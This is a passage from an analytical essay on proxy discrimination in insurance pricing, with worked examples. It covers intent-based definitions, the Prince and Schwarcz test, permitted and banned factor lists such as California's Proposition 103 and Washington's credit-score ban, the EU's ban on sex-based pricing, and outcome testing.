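Life insurers have taken a different position. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data*, Susan Neely, then head of the American Council of Life Insurers, says that underwriting should not discriminate "either directly or indirectly, period". Indirect discrimination is broader than anything in NCOIL's definition. But when Colorado proposed detailed rules for life insurers in February 2023, the council objected to the state's approach. Morelli (2023), in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, quotes the council's senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, who called the draft "extremely prescriptive" and said it seemed "unworkable". He expected the required data to yield little useful analysis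 and to discourage innovation, and he saw no clear benefit to consumers.

### A divided actuarial profession

Insurers rely on a standard that comes from actuaries. Gordon's slides quote a principle of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for property and casualty actuaries. Under this principle, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of expected future costs. Yet the society has also published a research series on race and insurance pricing, meant to steer the industry towards quantitative ways to address possible racial bias.

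The papers tend not to take sides. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (2022), for example, compares definitions without judging which is appropriate. Presenting the work to the NAIC, the society's Ken Williams sorted five definitions of proxy discrimination by whether they require intent. The courts' and NCOIL's definitions do, the NAIC's AI principles and a definition based on unnecessary outcomes don't, and the Federal Trade Commission's is unclear. Of the two that don't require intent, he asked, respectively, how insurers could avoid consequences they had not intended and how anyone would decide that an outcome was unnecessary.

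Later papers are more practical. *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination* (2024) surveys state regulators, and the first consideration it lists for actuaries is testing for algorithmic bias. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2024) is in the same series, but states that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of their employers.

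The American Academy of Actuaries asked Colorado to let insurers keep varying rates with expected cost, and to write rules that reduce "all forms of disproportionately negative outcomes", including unintended ones. These aims conflict, and the Academy responded that someone would have to analyse whether a gap between groups went beyond what costs could reasonably explain. A year later, the Academy (2023) published a survey of methods for finding and reducing unintended bias in property and casualty rates.

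Dorothy Andrews, an actuary and data scientist at the NAIC, has worried that fellow actuaries are not examining the social policies and practices that may have biased their data.

### Why a factor predicts

Her worry applies even to driving records. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 drivers. In each, 200 people drive fast and cost the insurer $1,000 a year each, while the other 800 cost $400 each, so both groups average $520 per driver. Police ticket half of the fast drivers in group B but only a quarter of those in group A, and they ticket nobody else. An insurer that prices by tickets will charge $1,000 to drivers who have one and about $481 to everyone else. These prices match the average cost of each class, but group B pays an average of $533 per driver and group A pays $507, solely because police ticket more of group B's fast drivers.

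Insurers can reply that this is an argument for better data, and in this example they would be right, because a device that recorded speed would remove the gap. But an insurer whose prices already match the costs of the classes it can identify has met the traditional standard, which doesn't require it to look for a better measure.

Birnbaum told NCOIL that a claim under federal housing law in the 1990s forced homeowners' insurers to re-examine their underwriting factors. They had used the age and value of a house, which shut out many communities of colour. After the claim, they switched to the condition of the house and its systems. Birnbaum said that this made insurance more available and predicted losses better. Shapo replied that defendants settle for many reasons, and that he knew of no record in which insurers had conceded that the old factors tracked race more closely than losses. The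 example shows how an outcome test could improve accuracy, but the minutes contain no data to establish whether it did.

Sometimes the higher losses are real and past discrimination helped to cause them. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, argues that long-standing discrimination in housing, jobs and finance is embedded in the economy from which insurers draw their factors. Gordon replies to complaints about urban auto premiums that claims cost more in cities: "it's place, not race". That would answer the charge that city drivers overpay for their risk, but it would leave open whether people should bear a cost that discrimination imposed on them. Birnbaum himself accepted that actuaries cannot separate out differences such as Black Americans' shorter life expectancy. Insurers would leave the question of who should bear such costs to legislators, who can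 subsidise premiums or pay to reduce the risk.

### Models without intent

NCOIL's definition covers an underwriter who picks a neighbourhood because of who lives there, but not the insurer in the parking example, which charged $120 for group membership without considering the groups. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, slides for an NCOIL hearing, Prince calls such results inevitable where the law bars insurers from using a trait that directly predicts losses. Kay Noonan, the NAIC's general counsel, noted that the dispute over intent is especially troubling with AI, which has no intent.

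Even an insurer that learned of its model's effect might fall outside the definition, since knowing about an effect is different from acting in order to produce it. Birnbaum warned that the definition would discourage companies from checking for such effects.

The industry has two main replies. Shapo told NCOIL that existing bans on rating by race cover proxy discrimination, and that regulators should use the powers they have before seeking more. But he takes proxy discrimination to exclude disparate impact, so this reply does little to address unintended proxies. The other reply is that legislators can ban any factor whose effects they dislike. Such a ban works for a single visible factor such as credit score, but not for a proxy built from many weak signals.

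Gordon also says that keeping intent in the definition "in no way limits" regulators' options for dealing with unintentional discrimination. This is partly true, because a state could prohibit unintended effects under another name. But NCOIL's text would set the meaning of proxy discrimination in all of an adopting state's regulatory material, so a regulator could not use an existing ban on proxy discrimination to address those effects. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked in the InsuranceNewsNet report why regulators needed the term at all if the real question was whether disparate impact was a problem.

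## The case for banning proxies that borrow their power from a protected trait

Law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) offer an answer to Ommen's question in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for one kind of disparate impact, in which a neutral factor stands in for a banned trait. They would stop this kind whether or not anyone intended it, and they treat disparate impact in general as a separate issue.

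### The two-part test

They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that effect. Prince put the second part of this definition more simply for NCOIL's legislators, saying that the factor predicts the outcome because it correlates with a trait that the law prohibits the firm from using.

Prince gave the legislators two insurance examples. In the first, an auto insurer might use a model to charge more to people who shop at a men's clothing store. If men make more claims, shopping there predicts claims only because most of the store's customers are men. An insurer that already knew each driver's sex would learn nothing more from the shopping. In the second, a life insurer might use a model to predict mortality from Facebook likes that are informative only because they reveal race.

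The same factor can be a proxy for one trait and not for another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than others to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims by revealing genetic risk, which makes it a proxy for genetic information. But membership probably isn't a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers. It would predict claims just as well in a model that included race, provided that things like income and access to healthcare explain racial differences in life expectancy.

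This makes the test narrower than many consumer advocates would like. Credit scores could in principle predict claims by revealing income, since poorer customers may be more likely to claim for a loss only slightly above their deductible. But Prince and Schwarcz think much of the evidence suggests that credit scores instead reflect how careful people are. If so, credit scoring passes their test, no matter how much it disadvantages poorer and minority customers.

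### Causal, opaque and indirect proxies

Whether better data can get rid of a proxy depends on why the banned trait predicts losses. The article distinguishes three possible reasons.

In causal proxy discrimination, the trait itself causes the loss. Almost everyone whose gene for Huntington's disease has more than a certain number of repeats will develop the disease, so no other data can make the gene irrelevant. A model without the test result could use family history or visits to a support group's website instead.

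In opaque proxy discrimination, the trait stands in for a cause that nobody understands or can easily measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but insurers have had little direct data on how carefully each person drives, so sex still helps them predict risk. Telematics could provide that data by recording things like sudden stops.

In indirect proxy discrimination, the protected trait stands in for something the firm could measure but hasn't. Suppose an employer needs tall workers and its hiring model has no data on height or sex. The model might use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer their sex, because sex predicts height. If the employer recorded height, the viewing data would no longer help.

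A single trait can fit all three descriptions. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons such as hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because of habits such as smoking, which insurers can ask about.

### Why models find substitutes

Prince and Schwarcz call a trait "directly predictive" if permitted data cannot capture its predictive power more directly, a definition that covers the causal and opaque cases. Their main claim is that banning the use of such a trait makes proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable".

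1. The law bans a trait that would still improve predictions after the insurer had used all its permitted data.
2. Training selects only for accurate predictions, so the model comes to rely on any permitted data that help to reveal the trait.
3. If regulators ban the most obvious substitute, the next best one becomes more valuable. A model without genetic tests or family history might use television viewing, spending and location.
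4. More data supply more substitutes.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. That step holds in the parking example but not in the wiring example, where a substitute for ethnicity would have had no predictive power to recover.

An "inevitable" effect can also be small, and the proxy effects that Abootalebi and colleagues found for gender were weak. Prince and Schwarcz accept that more data can end indirect proxy discrimination, and that opaque proxies may disappear once someone measures the real cause. Their prediction that the problem will grow is therefore most convincing for genetics and health, and less convincing for sex in auto insurance, where telematics already measures some of what sex is a proxy for.

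### Why accuracy is not a defence

Prince and Schwarcz argue that an insurer can't justify a proxy for a banned trait by showing that it reflects real differences in risk. State law already forbids price differences that don't reflect expected costs, so a separate ban on a trait would be superfluous unless it also applied when the trait predicts losses. Legislators who pass such a ban have accepted less accurate prices to protect a group from a particular outcome, and a good proxy for the trait brings that outcome back.

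Insurers used to discriminate against victims of domestic violence because victims were at greater risk of death, injury and property damage. Many states banned the practice, partly because victims who feared losing their insurance might avoid doctors or the police. If a model can identify victims from their browsing or the location of their phones, victims have the same reason to stay silent, even if nobody at the insurer knows that the model is doing this. Similarly, Congress restricted the use of genetic information because people were avoiding tests that could have helped them.

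*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022) discusses an older argument by Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who hesitated to condemn accurate proxies that nobody has noticed. They thought one reason to ban even accurate discrimination was that openly using a trait reinforces negative attitudes towards the group, which an unnoticed proxy does not do. This distinction is reasonable if a ban is meant to prevent stigma, but it has much less force if the ban is meant to spread a cost, because a woman with a BRCA variant pays the same higher premium whether or not anyone knows why.

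### What existing rules miss

Rules that require intent, such as NCOIL's definition, can catch redlining but miss unintended proxies. The federal statute on genetic information instead bans a list of inputs, which includes family history and visits to a genetic counsellor as well as test results. Prince and Schwarcz think such a list can work against a person looking for an obvious substitute, but no list can cover every combination of shopping, browsing and location data that might reveal a BRCA variant.

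Disparate impact law doesn't require proof of intent or a list of banned proxies, but it is generally unavailable under state insurance law. Where it does apply, an insurer can easily defend an accurate proxy as a business necessity. Removing the men's clothing store would make the predictions of claims worse, so the customer would struggle to propose an alternative that works as well.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich proposed a stricter defence in a mock judicial opinion about hiring, set in the world of the film *Zootopia*. The employer in the opinion has to show that its model's scores explain job performance and do not merely correlate with it. As Tschantz describes the proposal, an employer that fails is presumed to be using the protected trait. Applied to insurance, this rule would require the insurer to explain why the clothing store predicts claims, and the customer would no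 longer have to find a better model.

### Five remedies

Prince and Schwarcz offer five remedies and don't expect any of them to suit every law. The most drastic is to let firms use only factors that a regulator has approved. They consider this one of the most effective and perhaps the least likely to be adopted, because it removes most of the benefit of using AI. Insurers can also avoid expensive customers in other ways, such as by designing health plans that sick people won't want.

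The opposite approach is to give models more data so that they can, for example, use height directly instead of inferring sex. This helps with indirect proxies, but it makes causal and opaque ones more accurate and reduces customers' privacy.

A third option is to make firms collect data on protected traits and disclose how each group fares, as US mortgage lenders already do. Disclosure reveals disparate impact, which is only half of the test for proxy discrimination, but the pattern can suggest that a model is using proxies. Suppose two similar employers use AI in hiring, and only one pays for its workers' health insurance. If that employer hires far fewer people who have had genetic tests than the other does, its model may be using proxies for genetic risk.

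Firms could also build models that isolate the predictive power of variables other than the protected trait. They would include the trait when fitting the model, then treat everyone as having the population average of that trait when making predictions. To do this, a firm has to collect data on the trait and measure how well it predicts losses, which might tempt it to discriminate deliberately. If a government required the method, someone might also challenge it in court as a form of discrimination.

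The last proposal is to require a plausible causal story for the variables a model relies on most. A life insurer that analyses photographs could explain that stained teeth matter because they suggest smoking, but would struggle to explain why a hairstyle matters. New York's insurance regulator issued similar guidance to life insurers in 2019. Some models use as many as 70,000 variables, so nobody could explain them all. A plausible story is also weak evidence, because the insurer that charged roofers more than nurses could point to roofers' long drives even if the real reason were that most roofers are men.

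### One factor under three definitions

The men's clothing store example shows how this definition differs from its two main rivals, which are based on intent (as NCOIL's is) or on outcomes. Suppose that half of an auto insurer's customers are men and that a quarter of all customers shop at the store. Men make up 80% of the shoppers and 40% of everyone else. The insurer doesn't record sex. It charges shoppers $660 and other customers $580, equal to each group's average cost to the insurer. Since 40% of men but 10% of women shop there, men pay $612 on average and women pay $588.

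At least two sets of facts could produce these prices:

- **Sex explains the difference.** Men cost $700 each and women cost $500, and shopping at the store makes no difference within either sex.
- **Distance explains the difference.** The store is in a remote retail park, so its customers drive further. Shoppers of either sex cost $660, and other customers of either sex cost $580.

| Definition | Question | If sex explains the difference | If distance explains it |
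|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the insurer choose the factor in order to charge men more? | No | No |
| Source of predictive power | Does the factor predict claims because it correlates with sex? | Yes | No |
| Disparate outcome | Do men pay more on average? | Yes | Yes |

Under the intent definition, the insurer commits proxy discrimination in neither case, while under a pure outcome definition it does so in both, even when the $80 is a charge for extra driving. Only the definition based on the source of predictive power distinguishes the two cases, which is its main attraction. But it is hard to prove which case applies, because the insurer's records would look the same in both.

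### Later attempts to define a proxy

Schwarcz returned to the subject in *Health-Based Proxy Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence, and Big Data* (2021). The relevant federal laws on health include the Affordable Care Act and statutes on pregnancy, disability, age and genetic information. Health is a natural case for the theory because it directly predicts medical costs. Sloan and Warner (2019) take a much broader view in *The Proxy Problem*, arguing that proxies raise questions of equal opportunity far beyond protected groups. They would give a federal agency such as the Federal Trade Commission a role in regulating proxies.

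Tschantz, a computer scientist, made the most careful comparison of definitions. A test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a racial proxy when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Definitions that count any factor correlated with a protected trait as a proxy make this mistake. Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids it by counting a factor as a proxy only if its ability to reveal the trait led the model to use it.

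Even so, Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct. The term "proxy discrimination" fits better the more accurately a factor reveals the trait, the more strongly it affects decisions and the more it disadvantages the group, with no firm cut-off. These differences of degree are a problem for a definition that covers any factor useful "at least in part" because of a protected trait. Under that definition, the insurer would be discriminating by proxy even if $79 of the store's $80 surcharge came from distance and $1 from sex. A workable statute would need to set a minimum for the protected trait's contribution.

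More recent proposals try to quantify the strength of proxies. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for proxies and suggests comparing the available decision tools. The law would favour the tool with the least total "proxy power", and legislators could cap the permitted amount as they learned more. The comparison is straightforward when two tools produce the same results but harder when their results differ.

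A 2026 proposal would stop asking why a factor predicts. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, complains that arguments over whether something is "really" a proxy tend to end in contested judgments. Swisher would instead measure how much a model's output reveals about a protected trait, using mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here X is the trait, Y is the output, and the sum covers every combination of the two. With two equally large groups, the result is 0 bits if the output reveals nothing about group membership and 1 bit if it reveals membership with certainty. Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants:

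I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.278 bits

If the law set a ceiling of 0.1 bits, a court would presume that this model discriminates by proxy. The firm could rebut the presumption by showing that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design is available.

The test is easy to calculate and assesses the model as a whole, which suits proxies made of many weak signals. But it doesn't separate proxies from other disparities. The wiring example has the same 80–20 proportions as the hiring example, so the insurer's prices also score 0.278 bits, although ethnicity explained none of the difference in cost. The clothing store scores only about 0.09 bits and passes, even when sex explains the entire surcharge. A $1 surcharge would also score the same as an $80 one. Swisher's list of areas for such rules omits insurance, though it isn't meant to be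 complete.

### Whether a court could establish why a factor predicts

Prince and Schwarcz themselves say that proxy discrimination is fairly easy to identify in theory but "immensely difficult" in practice. A court would first need data on the protected trait. An expert could then add customers' sex to the clothing store model. The store's estimated effect would fall from $80 to zero if sex explained the surcharge and stay at $80 if distance did. Statisticians can measure this change without knowing the insurer's motives.

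Getting the data may be hard. Most states bar insurers from collecting information about traits such as race, and a firm that has tested its own model may not have to share the results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. Swisher reports that in May 2026 the court refused to order Workday to give him its bias-testing data. The court accepted that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and that the testing served as legal advice, but noted that he might still be able to get the underlying data. Law firms now advise companies to run such tests through their lawyers. Fagan would rely on plaintiffs to propose less discriminatory alternatives, but only if they can get testing data.

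Two experts could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Tschantz gives an example in which two factors are identical and each predicts the outcome perfectly. Ridge regression, a common method that tends to share weight among correlated factors, gives either one a coefficient of 1 when it is alone in the model and 0.5 when both are present. Whichever factor an expert starts with will seem to be a proxy for the other, because its coefficient falls when the other is added. Real factors are rarely identical, but many are correlated closely enough to cause a milder version of this problem.

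Whether the store counts as a proxy for sex can also depend on which other variables are in the model. Suppose that men cost more to insure than women only because they drive further, and that the insurer has no mileage data. The customer's expert adds sex to the model, finds that the store no longer has an effect, and concludes that the store is a proxy for sex. The insurer's expert adds mileage as well, finds that sex no longer has an effect either, and concludes that the store was a proxy for mileage. Both calculations are correct. Prince and Schwarcz would call this indirect proxy discrimination, but a court could adopt that view only if the law specified which comparison to make.

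*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses algorithms to look for places where a program uses a proxy, and leaves people to decide which of those uses are inappropriate. A legislature could settle much of that judgment in advance by specifying the trait, the other variables to include, the statistical method and the smallest effect that counts. A court could then ask how much of a factor's effect remains when the model includes the trait, which is a narrower question than why the factor predicts.

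That would be manageable for one factor in a GLM. But if a model combines a hundred weak signals, each signal's effect might shift too little to count, even though the signals together predict the trait almost perfectly. The court would then have to examine the final prices and estimate how much of each price depends on inferring the trait.

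## The case for limiting what insurers may use

If the law told insurers which facts they may use, a court would need none of this analysis. A regulator could read the rating factors in an insurer's filing and reject any filing that included a forbidden one. Nobody would have to prove why a factor predicts losses or collect data on customers' race. Insurers would know what a model may contain before they built it, and a customer who saw a forbidden question on an application could complain without hiring a statistician.

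Many supporters also object to some factors for reasons unrelated to proxies. When California ended the use of gender in auto rates, its insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, wanted rates to depend on "factors within a driver's control", according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019). People who take this view can accept that marital status and credit history predict claims and still want to ban their use.

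Legislators can either list the factors that insurers may not use (a banned list) or list the only factors they may use (a permitted list). The difference matters most for new data. If an insurer discovers that grocery purchases predict car accidents, under a banned list it can use them until legislators or regulators notice and object. Under a permitted list, it first has to persuade a regulator to allow them. A permitted list was the most drastic of Prince and Schwarcz's five remedies.

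### Proposition 103's permitted list

In 1988, California voters limited the factors that auto insurers may use to set premiums. Under the California Insurance Code's *Section 1861.02* (2020), which Proposition 103 created, driving record must count most towards a premium, followed by annual mileage, years of driving experience and then any other factors the commissioner has approved. The first three are mandatory and the rest are optional. Using any criterion without approval counts as unfair discrimination, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Ison v. Lara* (2026). This differs sharply from the traditional meaning, because an unapproved factor is unlawful no matter how well it predicts losses. The optional factors include the type of vehicle, academic standing and marital status. An insurer that wants to use one must file a plan showing how each category changes the price and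 support the differences with past claims. The commissioner's regulations also ban the use of race, language, religion, national origin, age, sexual orientation and other traits.

Proposition 103 is unusual because it ranks rating factors by importance. Its supporters promised in the ballot pamphlet, which the same court quoted in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), that insurers would have to base rates "on your driving record first, rather than on where you live". But the measure did not define importance, and there was no generally accepted way to measure a factor's influence, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*. Rules from Commissioner Chuck Quackenbush let insurers give more weight to optional factors, most often zip code, than to mandatory ones. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that,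 eighteen years after the vote, a later commissioner, John Garamendi, was proposing to end this.

The regulation on weights, section 2632.8 of the California Code of Regulations, calculates a factor's weight from the base rate, the share of customers in each category and how far each category's price differs from the average. Roughly, the weight is the average amount by which the factor moves a premium up or down. Suppose the base rate is $1,000. One driver in ten has had an accident and pays 1.45 times that, while the others pay 0.95 times. The driving record then moves the average premium by

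10% × $450 + 90% × $50 = $90

Now suppose half the customers live in an expensive territory and pay 1.1 times the base rate, while the other half pay 0.9 times. Territory moves every premium by $100, so it outweighs the driving record, even though an accident raises a driver's premium by about half and moving to the expensive territory raises it by less than a quarter. The insurer must reduce the effect of territory or increase that of the driving record, even if both effects matched its claims exactly.

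Californians accept some loss of accuracy in return for prices that depend more on driving. But the regulation compares each optional factor individually with the mandatory ones, so several optional factors with modest weights could together move premiums more than the driving record does.

### Marital status

The current dispute shows how hard it can be to remove a factor from a permitted list. In 2022 Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers asked a court to make the commissioner remove marital status, whose use they said cost unmarried people about $56 to $100 more. They did not dispute that marital status was related to losses, but argued that Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey California's civil rights laws and that legislators had added marital status to the main civil rights statute in 2005.

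In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal rejected the argument two to one. The civil rights law gives nobody a right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and the majority held that the 1996 regulation permitting marital status was such a law. Legislators had also amended a separate auto insurance statute in 2008 to forbid higher premiums based on traits in the civil rights law. But the amendment's sponsor had said on the record that it would not change the optional factors and that only the commissioner could do so. Justice Tucher dissented, reasoning that insurers had to obey later amendments to the civil rights law, so the commissioner could no longer approve rates that treated unmarried drivers worse.

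Under the majority's reading, a factor's place on the permitted list protected it from a later, more general ban. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, said that letting insurers use marital status "turns Prop 103 upside down", in a Los Angeles Times report that his organisation, Consumer Watchdog, republished. According to that report, only a handful of states, including Massachusetts and Hawaii, bar the factor.

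Commissioner Ricardo Lara himself then proposed to end insurers' use of marital status. Insurance Journal quotes him as saying that premiums should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married". The California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) dates the proposal to 16 September and announces no hearing or final rule through 13 November. Unless the department has since adopted the change, insurers can still use marital status. Lara leaves office in January 2027, so the decision may fall to his successor.

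If the proposal succeeds, married drivers will probably pay somewhat more. If an insurer with equal numbers of married and unmarried customers replaced a $100 price difference with a single price, it would charge each married driver $50 more and each unmarried driver $50 less. Defenders of risk-based pricing would call this a subsidy. Lara argues that personal circumstances have nothing to do with how someone drives, but insurers could reply that a factor unrelated to losses would never have qualified for the list.

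### Credit scores and the Washington experiment

Most states let insurers use credit history, and those that don't have usually put it on a list of banned rating factors. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that California, Maryland and Massachusetts ban it in pricing homeowners' insurance. A 2021 Consumer Reports list also included Michigan, both there and among the states that restrict credit information in auto insurance.

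Washington briefly joined them in March 2021, when its insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule against using credit information to price auto, homeowners' and renters' insurance. He argued that the pandemic and federal relief for borrowers had made credit histories unreliable. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) found that before the rule, Washington drivers with clean records but poor credit paid at least 36% more for auto insurance, even at the insurer with the smallest penalty. In Seattle the average penalty was $508 a year.

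The rule took effect in June, and a judge overturned it in October because Kreidler had not justified acting by emergency order. He adopted it again through the normal process in early 2022, but legal proceedings kept it on hold until a court struck it down that August. He did not appeal, and the ban was never reinstated.

Those few months gave economists a rare chance to study a ban that began and ended while insurers and customers stayed largely the same. Blonz and colleagues had data on 70 million homeowners' policies across the country, linked to mortgages, credit scores and estimates of each property's disaster risk. In 2024, homeowners in the bottom fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more than those in the top fifth for similar coverage, a difference equal to 24% of the average premium. Across the whole sample, going from the best credit group to the worst raised premiums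 about as much as going from the lowest disaster risk to the highest.

The economists tracked premiums in Washington by policy renewal month from 2018 to early 2024 to isolate the ban's effect. Homeowners with low credit scores paid around $175 a year less under the ban, and those with high scores paid around $100 more. The ban removed about 70% of the premium gap between credit groups, but the gap quickly returned when the ban ended. The ban had no measurable effect on how much coverage people bought, on mortgage delinquency or on early repayment.

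Insurers could comply by replacing every customer's credit factor with the same "neutral factor", set to keep the insurer's total premiums constant. The rule therefore mostly moved costs from some customers to others. Kreidler had expected as many customers to see increases as decreases, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2021). Opponents complained that people who changed insurers to escape an increase lost loyalty discounts and accident forgiveness, and that older customers suffered most.

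This is good evidence that banning a strong factor changes prices, but weaker evidence about the long-run effects. An insurer that expects to win in court has little reason to look for substitutes for credit scores, while one facing a permanent ban has years to find them. As a rough comparison, the price gap between the worst and best credit groups was about $382 in states without a ban and about $170 in California, Maryland and Massachusetts, which have permanent bans, after adjusting for coverage, deductible, disaster risk and state.

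The gap was less than half as large, but it remained. Blonz and colleagues suggest that insurers may be using claims history and other permitted facts that correlate with credit, or that the bans may not cover everything. Other features of the states with bans could also explain part of the difference. The results are broken down by credit score, not race, so they do not show how much of the saving went to any racial group.

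Whether the transfer was fair depends partly on why credit predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz thought the evidence pointed to carefulness. Blonz and colleagues found some support for a different explanation, that people with little spare money are more likely to claim for damage that others would pay for themselves. Claims were more frequent in zip codes with lower average credit scores. Neglected maintenance seemed a poor explanation, since the price gap also existed for new homes. The claims data cover areas rather than individual customers, so the question remains open. But if lack of savings is the reason, insurers that use credit scores charge people more because they can't afford to absorb a loss, which is often why people buy insurance.

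### Equal prices for men and women in the EU

The European Union's ban on sex as a pricing factor covers far more insurance than any of these state rules. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services barred insurers from charging different premiums or paying different benefits based on sex, but let member states make an exception where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged it.

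In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Test-Achats. The court held that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's purpose of equal treatment. It struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012, and the ban applies to contracts made since then. The ruling did not depend on whether men and women present the same risk. As Boonen and colleagues note, the ban remains in force, and many European insurers have responded by no longer asking customers their sex.

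Insurers could still use other factors that correlate with sex, provided that those factors affect risk in their own right. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, they may use engine size even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. This requirement resembles Prince and Schwarcz's test and is hard to enforce for the same reason, because it is difficult to show why a factor predicts risk. An insurer that has stopped recording sex can't easily check whether it meets the requirement.

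How much of the old price gap survives a ban depends on how well the remaining factors reveal the banned trait. Suppose that half of an insurer's customers are men, that men cost $700 each and women $500, and that occupation affects costs only by revealing sex. If the insurer ignores occupation, everyone pays $600. Now suppose it divides occupations into two equally large classes, one 80% men and the other 20% men. It charges $660 and $540, so men pay $636 on average and women pay $564. The ban has cut the gap from $200 to $72, and 36% of it survives. In general, if the groups' costs differ by the same amount for every combination of permitted facts,

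share of the gap recovered by inference = variance of P(d | x) ÷ variance of D

Here D is 1 for customers with the trait and 0 for everyone else, and P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with permitted facts x has the trait. The result is 0 if those facts reveal nothing about the trait and 1 if they reveal it with certainty.

Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, looked for this kind of substitution by comparing what British motor insurers charged drivers in different occupations before and after December 2012. McDonald found evidence that insurers had begun to use occupation as a stand-in for sex when pricing young drivers. Men's and women's risks differ most among the young, so a substitute for sex is most useful to insurers for that group.

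A single price for both sexes also depends on who buys. In the same example, with no information on occupation, the price would rise from $600 to $640 if men became 70% of customers, which is $140 more than each woman's expected cost. Boonen and colleagues warn of this adverse selection, especially where an insurer has many more customers of one sex.

### Unlisted proxies, new data and territory

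A list of banned factors leaves insurers free to use every proxy it doesn't name. This matters little when those proxies are poor substitutes for the banned factors, which may be why Washington's ban had a large effect. But an insurer that could identify a customer's group 98% of the time, as with the 101 products described earlier, could restore more than 90% of the gap without using any banned factor. Supporters can reply that a partial reduction is still worth having.

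A permitted list avoids this problem by stopping the insurer from using data on those products. Critics object that it also stops insurers from using better information. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation*, criticises a system that prescribes a formula for auto rates and makes insurers justify any other factors. Speed and hard braking, for example, are much closer to the cause of accidents than marital status is, but neither appears by name among Proposition 103's mandatory factors. The California Legislature's recent bill *AB311* notes that neither the measure nor its ballot materials defined "driving safety record", so one could argue that the phrase already covers data on speed and braking.

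A permitted list that excludes direct measures of driving can preserve proxies that those measures would have made useless. Its defenders reply that the commissioner can add a factor at any time without new legislation, and that insurers should bear the burden of proof because they have the claims data. They can also point out that mileage already ranks second on California's list. These are fair answers if the regulator acts quickly. But marital status has been on the list for thirty years, which suggests that regulators may be slow to add or remove factors.

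Even an approved factor can be a proxy for a protected trait. California forbids insurers to use age but requires them to use years of driving experience, which usually rise with age. Territory can be a proxy for race in the same way. Suppose that 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the expensive territory from the earlier example, where drivers pay $1,100 instead of $900. Group B then pays $120 more on average than group A. If the rule on weights makes the insurer cut territory's weight from $100 to $80, the two prices become $1,080 and $920, and the gap falls to $96. The insurer can make this change without knowing any customer's race, which is a real advantage of the Californian design, but without data on race nobody can tell from the filing that a $96 gap remains.

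A regulator could go further and bar insurers from using territory at all, as Massachusetts and Mississippi had done for property insurance by 2012. That would make people in areas with few claims pay for claims elsewhere, even where the difference comes from hailstorms or traffic. Supporters of limits who want to keep some geographic pricing have to accept that it will affect racial groups unequally.

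Insurers can also reintroduce excluded facts through group discounts, which is how occupation and education affected prices in California. Insurance Journal's *California Proposes Major Change on Auto Insurance Group Discounts* (2019) reports that a quarter of insured Californians received such a discount, worth between 1.5% and 25.9% depending on the insurer. Consumer Watchdog's *California Moves to Curtail Job and Education-Based Auto Insurance Discrimination* reports that state investigators found less educated drivers in poorer zip codes, where people of colour predominated, paid up to 25% more. The state's insurance department drafted rules to stop insurers from reserving discounts for graduates and well-paid professions.

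A regulator who knows what to look for can spot a discount for engineers in a filing. A single "risk score" from an outside company is harder to police, because that one approved factor might contain hundreds of facts the regulator never approved. A list of permitted factors can still work if it applies to everything that goes into the score, but the regulator then needs access to the vendor's model, and checking compliance is no longer as simple as reading a list of factors.

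## The case for testing outcomes, and Colorado's law

A regulator who cannot see inside a vendor's risk score can still look at the decisions an insurer makes with it. If a life insurer uses a score built from hundreds of facts to accept or decline applicants, the regulator can tell it to sort its past applications by race and compare the approval rates. The comparison works whatever went into the score, and nobody has to prove that anyone intended the result.

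The main advantage of outcome testing over rules about intent or inputs is that it can detect the combined effect of many weak signals, even if banning any one of them would achieve little. It also gives insurers more freedom than a list of permitted data does, because they can start using a useful new kind of data without approval, provided the results are acceptable.

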